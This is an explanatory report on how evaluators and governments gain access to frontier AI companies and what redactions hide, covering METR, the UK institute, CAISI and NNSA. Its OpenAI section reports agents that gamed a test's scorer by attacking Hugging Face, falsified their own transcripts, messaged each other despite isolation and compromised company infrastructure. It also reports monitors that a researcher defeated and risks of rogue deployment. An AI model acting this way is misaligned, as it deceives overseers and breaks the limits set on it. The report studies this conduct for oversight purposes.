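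METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. A METR researcher had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the monitors on its agents, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. A reader of Anthropic's documents could have learned how the monitors were meant to work, but not how easily a skilled person could defeat them.

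METR still relied partly on the companies' own statements. It judged that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to catch misbehaviour, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. It also measured how well the models performed without written reasoning, which gave it some evidence that did not depend on those statements.

METR itself described the pilot's weaknesses. A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process and left. The option also gave the companies leverage even if no company used it, because METR knew while it was writing that a participant unhappy with its private report could still withdraw.

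Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this a subjective judgement. It admitted that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the report did not mark these cuts.

METR's dependence on good relations with the companies also affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is ordinary editing, and it would bias the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, which was worse for readers because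 a verdict on the industry as a whole gives little help to someone deciding whether to believe Google's system card or Meta's.

A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one was hardly favorable to the four participants. METR's admissions also make the report more credible, since an assessor trying to please the companies would have had little reason to publish them. But readers can't tell from these admissions which details are missing.

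### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second major investigation was of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

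Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the team read came from its last week.

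These terms excluded some of the most important matters. The team did not investigate the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also did not assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, or ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The report can therefore support claims about what the agents did that week, but not a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

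#### Getting the data

OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. Staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team objected in its draft reports that it could not tell how complete this material was. OpenAI invited it back for two more two-day visits, and on the last one supplied 1,196 transcripts that a simple text search had found. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

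The team then tested whether its collection was missing important agents. It drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the main message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if the team had traced every message, the 95% confidence interval would allow up to about 3.6% of messages to have come from missing agents. The check also depends on the copy of the board that OpenAI supplied.

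Assessors who receive records from a company should run this kind of check whenever they can. Without it, a thousand selected transcripts may be no better as evidence than ten. The team could run the check here because the agents had left two records of the same events to compare.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had. But the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them. All the cases the team found were small and obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The team therefore had to consider tampering by the agents as well as by the company.

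The team's access had other limits. The team could not question the research model that had done most of the hacking, which OpenAI had also shut off from its own researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask staff for data. It did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how they had put the datasets together.

#### Letting AI read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the searching and summarising. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

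Sol was also implicated in the attack, since about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. METR saw no case in which Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express, and Greenblatt jokingly described the whole effort as a "slop-vestigation".

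The errors matter more for some findings than for others. The number of agents on the message board is probably about right, because a plain text search can count them. The account of why the agents joined the attack is less certain, because it depends on a few passages that the AI selected from a huge mass of text, and the team could not always read enough of the surrounding transcript to check the summaries.

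METR argues that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That's plausible, but OpenAI decided how much time it had. Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the team would have published a poorer account and might not have known what was wrong with it.

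#### Critics and defenders

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company is repairing the damage. Shlegeris is not a hostile outsider, since Greenblatt is his chief scientist. METR's own list of exclusions supports his account of what the investigation left out.

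Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objects to the industry's attitude more broadly. She told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, and that AI companies could provide it too. Her comparison is a good argument against the view that trade secrets make inspection impossible, though it doesn't settle what an inspector may publish afterwards.

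OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication of their report and set an important precedent. METR also praised the company for answering questions, supplying further data and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. Both defences are fair but limited. OpenAI agreed to more access than it had promised, which improved the report, but the team was there by invitation, and a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite it back.

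OpenAI's own report on the incident covers the full two months in less depth. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents. METR summarized those instructions, including a clear limit on how the agents were allowed to solve their tasks. METR's report therefore fills some gaps in OpenAI's account of the main attack, but readers have only OpenAI's account of the later compromise of its infrastructure.

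### Payment and other kinds of dependence

In line with its policy of taking no money from AI companies, METR charged no fee for the OpenAI investigation, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free model access during the six days. METR also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it could not remove.

The free use, worth $400,000, was small beside METR's other income. It equals a little over 0.5% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It was also spent on reading OpenAI's data, so it was closer to an expense allowance than a reward.

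METR depended on OpenAI far more for access. The team could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and it read them with OpenAI's model under a rate limit that OpenAI set. Over the three visits, the company raised that limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A policy against taking fees does not address this kind of dependence.

In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR wrote that it was aware the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the same pressure in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. She thinks evaluators know that they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them so.

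Companies also take a risk when they share secrets with an assessor, so a company that worries about leaks isn't necessarily making an excuse. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

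### How to read a redaction statement

In a redaction statement, an assessor discloses whether the company removed anything before publication and how much the removal matters. METR's agreements let it disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether the findings depend significantly on the missing material. Readers should check that an assessor was allowed to disclose redactions, because otherwise the absence of a statement could mean either that the company removed nothing or that the assessor couldn't mention it.

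The statement on the OpenAI investigation reads, in part, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The word "additional" means that this assurance does not cover the cuts marked in the report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

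The phrase "important to our conclusions" matters even more. Suppose an assessor reads records of ten monitoring failures and concludes that the monitoring is unreliable. The company then removes nine of the records. If the assessor thinks one serious failure justifies the conclusion, it can honestly write that nothing important to its conclusions is missing. But a reader who sees only one failure will think failures are rarer than the assessor knows they are.

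The statement about redacted information does not cover other changes. After hearing OpenAI's comments, METR corrected errors in the OpenAI report and revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such revisions can improve a report, but they can also soften it, and nobody can tell from the statement whether that happened.

#### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on its researchers' 11 weeks at the company, opens by warning readers that they will have to take a great deal on trust. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

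METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

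Redaction does the most damage when the hidden evidence is ambiguous, because readers get one team's interpretation and can't compare it with another's. If the evidence pointed clearly one way, most competent assessors would reach the same conclusion, and readers would lose little by relying on one of them. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence in this case had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

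Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

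Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in a personal capacity that the field is not ready to rely on private verdicts. Companies seldom make structured claims that someone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant certifying a company's books can apply rules that other accountants know, but an AI assessor often has to invent the method before applying it, so other researchers need the evidence to improve the method.

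Inside access can still expose a misleading public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic said there that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

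This difference affected a safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

#### Evidence that never reached the draft

A company can keep evidence confidential without redacting anything, by leaving it out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic summarised but did not publish. METR had seen some of this material in other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it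 out.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was more informative about redactions. METR compared the public version with the original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, so readers learned what an outsider thought of them as well as that they existed.

The table sets out what four of these statements leave open.

| Publication | What METR disclosed | What readers still can't tell |
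|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies | Beyond the cuts it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing | How much supporting detail the companies removed, and whether another company withdrew |
| METR on the OpenAI incident | Beyond the cuts it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing | How far OpenAI's comments changed the emphasis and tone |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Whether another expert would interpret that evidence in the same way |
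| METR on Anthropic's February risk report | There were no specific redactions to comment on | Whether Anthropic had good reason to leave out the internal evidence it relied on |

The statement on the speed of Anthropic's research gives readers the clearest idea of how much they are missing, although it looks the worst. The other statements may accompany reports with fewer cuts, or they may only reflect an assessor's opinion that the cuts didn't matter.

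### Staff who talk to assessors

Assessors given access inside a company depend on employees to find records and explain them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to the Associated Press (2026), he said on X that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that in his last call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the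 access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

All three fired employees called the reasons pretexts and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it called the matter a breach of trust. OpenAI also said, in a statement reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

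The two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee could regard an explanation to METR as part of the job, while a manager regarded it as an unauthorised disclosure. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has not published specifics, and an employee who published the messages to prove their innocence might disclose confidential information.

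The dismissals can make future assessments worse even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Employees who don't know exactly what they may share will tend to share less. An assessor may then get a technically correct answer but not the remark that would have led it to a different dataset. No redaction statement would show that omission. The three researchers reported that the firings had already had a chilling effect on their former colleagues, but they are not neutral witnesses, since they were the ones dismissed.

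A company and an assessor could both protect themselves by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which employees may speak, which subjects are off limits and who decides in doubtful cases. METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help employees speak openly about their managers, but not if the company could later treat an honest answer as a leak.

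### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, before the dismissals, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about inside access that also covered what evaluators could publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Both companies also signed a White House accord that supports independent evaluation.

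Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

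*An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had begun work with employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

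Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and only METR has the highest.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Known participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly | None named |
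| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, so a favourable review should count for less than one from METR, even if SecureBio is just as competent and honest. An unfavourable review should not be discounted in this way, since Anthropic would have approved it against its own interest. Anthropic has agreed to consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review.

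Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The investment could train many more evaluators than donations would support. It would also tie a large part of the new profession financially to a company whose models those evaluators will judge, which METR aims to prevent by refusing fees.

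McCandlish described METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research as separate work that began well before the embedding programme, so it does not count as a result of this pledge. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications included no report from the six embedded staff.

OpenAI has done less on its pledge. It reaffirmed the commitment after the dismissals, and in November announced the more limited programme with four organisations. Outsiders have had access to its systems for other purposes. On 22 October, METR published results from a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The results are useful to OpenAI, but testing one system for three weeks is a much narrower task than following a company's decisions from day to day.

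Mother Jones reported that access for METR and similar organisations is still at both companies' discretion. METR has promised to describe the scope of its access, and any limits on it, in its first report as an embedded evaluator. Readers will then be able to see how narrow Anthropic's "narrowly defined" redactions are and whether METR contested any of them.

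## Government testing and need-to-know access

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few private assessors have. They work by need-to-know access, meaning that sensitive material goes only to named people or bodies whose task requires it. The public may later get a detailed report or nothing at all. During 2026 the UK's testers kept publishing, while their American counterparts largely stopped.

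### Two institutes that depend on agreements

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. No statute entitles either to see a model before release, so they rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

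These agreements can give testers extensive access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the developers that let CAISI test models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement does not mention company records or training data, so testers may know a model well but know little about how its developer runs its safeguards.

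Time is often short as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, fuller tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and expert attacks or studies with human participants can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues report less than a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have left time for the automated tests but hardly for anything deeper.

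In the same document, the institute says the science is too young for independent tests to act as a "certification", a confident assurance that a system is safe. It describes the tests as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. The institute wrote this before February 2025 and has improved its methods since, but its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview still describes what the model did under stated conditions and doesn't judge whether it is safe. Readers of a system card that mentions testing by the UK institute therefore still need to know what the tests found.

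### How the American centre went quiet

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells several agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for a public report.

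A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House also withheld the voluntary framework that the order called for, although the order does not make it classified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so the people who would rely on the test results knew less about the rules than the companies being tested.

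In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

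Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published a chemistry test it had built with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 models on 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The finding is useful for understanding models in general, but it doesn't replace the centre's own reports on particular unreleased models.

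### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it generally. Anthropic's system card attributes the decision to a large increase in the model's capabilities. Only a limited set of partners got access, for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the company said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most researchers could not test whether the model deserved its reputation.

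The UK's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it early access. The institute had tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare this one with earlier systems on a like-for-like basis, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. It published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems.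 But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the report is a poor guide to how often such an attack would work. The three successes still show that the model can carry one out.

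The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Part of the report was out of date within weeks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that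 the institute had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking skills from eight months to 4.7, and that the newest models had improved even faster than that.

Much of the evidence about risk was not published. According to its risk report on the model, Anthropic removed text that could help someone misuse a model, as well as commercially sensitive text that would benefit the public too little to justify publishing it. Technical employees could read the full version, and the company promised to share it with some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

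An outsider in April could therefore be fairly confident that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its predecessors and that Anthropic had a real reason to restrict it. The UK report was good evidence of danger, which is easier to establish than safety, but it gave no grounds for judging whether the company's safeguards worked, how the model behaved when nobody had told it to attack anything, or whether it was dangerous in other fields.

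### A secret result in the developer's words

Two months later the US government acted on evidence it did not publish. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to block foreign nationals anywhere from accessing either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described the order as the first time the administration had required an AI company to restrict access to a model.

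Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its defence, the company cited thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards by the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own teams. It did not report how often those attacks succeeded, but said that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

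The dispute turned out to concern a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company still trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI published no results, so the public has only a paraphrase from the company whose product was tested.

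According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but this is not a technical finding. Officials cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of users on 26 June, and Fortune noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy them. The public record is consistent with the government having overreacted and then corrected itself, and also with Anthropic having fixed a significant weakness.

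### When the answer key is secret

The case for testers with security clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons. US law treats information about how to design or make them as classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. A university biologist can usually write and grade a virology test, because researchers share the answers even when nobody should publish the questions. In nuclear weapons design, the answers are secret too. If a model gives two different figures for the same component, a physicist without a clearance may be unable to tell which is right. A cleared physicist who marked the correct figure in front of the developer would give away a secret.

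The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since early 2024. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed that the company did not run its own evaluations of nuclear risk and did not publish NNSA's. NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the developer has to trust the assessor's findings without seeing the details, as the public normally does.

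Through the partnership, NNSA also drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's classification low enough to share with Anthropic's technical staff, who could use it without knowing the secrets behind it. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic filter, announced in August 2025, that sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in early tests. That figure measures how well the filter follows the list, but only someone with NNSA's knowledge could judge whether the list covers what a weapons programme would need.

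Readers of that system card could conclude that qualified people had tested the models and influenced the safeguards, but not that the models had passed.

### Reports that developers file in confidence

Some developers must also send authorities written reports that the public never sees in full. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, has its own requirements.

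| What the developer files | When | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: the company's safety framework | Within five business days of confirming it | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks |
| EU code: a report on each model's risks and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases | The AI Office, without redactions unless national-security law requires them | A summary, on the same condition |
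| EU Act and code: serious incidents | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| SB 53: a summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, since public-records law does not apply |
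| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

The Act's confidentiality rules bind the officials in Brussels who read these files. The Californian office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.

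A filing is still the developer's own account, but it should be more reliable than a system card because the company has less excuse to leave out sensitive evidence and risks a fine if it misleads the authority. The quarterly Californian summaries also cover models used inside a company, which a system card written for a public release may not. However, the developer decides how to assess these risks, and someone in the office needs the time and skill to spot a bad assessment in a confidential report.

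Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, using outside experts if it wishes. The Act set August 2026 as the date when enforcement by the Commission could begin. Neither the UK nor the US institute has a comparable power.

### Reasons to trust official testers, and reasons not to

Security clearances are also useful outside nuclear physics. The UK institute notes that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and methods. A private tester without that information may spend weeks on a danger that no real group is pursuing.

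Governments also don't need a developer's fee, though they aren't fully independent of companies' resources. In June, Anthropic promised US testers a significant allocation of computing power and help from its staff. Public money can also be scarce. CAISI's yearly budget is a fraction of the commitments METR alone raised in six months. The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties organisation, reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the civilian cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the classified tests. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) expected the scheme to offer only performative reassurance.

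Testers with legal power have a real advantage. The June order shows that Washington can take a model away from its users overnight, but the institutes that do the testing still depend on companies to give them access. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it had let US bodies test the model but not the UK institute, according to a Financial Times report that ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises. British officials feared a protectionist shift among US technology companies. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

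A more innocent explanation may be that Anthropic had recently paused some external hacking tests after an incident involving Claude and the UK institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports the pause but doesn't explain why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently from Mythos 5, which the institute did test. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Either way, a tester that can lose access without warning has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, the same pressure METR described.

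Political pressure is the most obvious danger for CAISI. In April the Commerce Department dropped CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, and a spokesman said only that the department had chosen another scientist, Chris Fall (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). Fall resigned a few months later. Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to those officials could bring the centre more prominence and money. Nobody has shown that officials changed a result, but no results are public, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice if they had.

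A government that buys AI also has an interest in the results of its safety tests. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The NSA is part of that department, and Executive Order 14409 asks agencies to help government bodies get access to the same advanced models that the order wants assessed. An official who finds a serious fault might delay a tool that colleagues want. An intelligence agency may also regard a model's hacking ability as an asset. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) further objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

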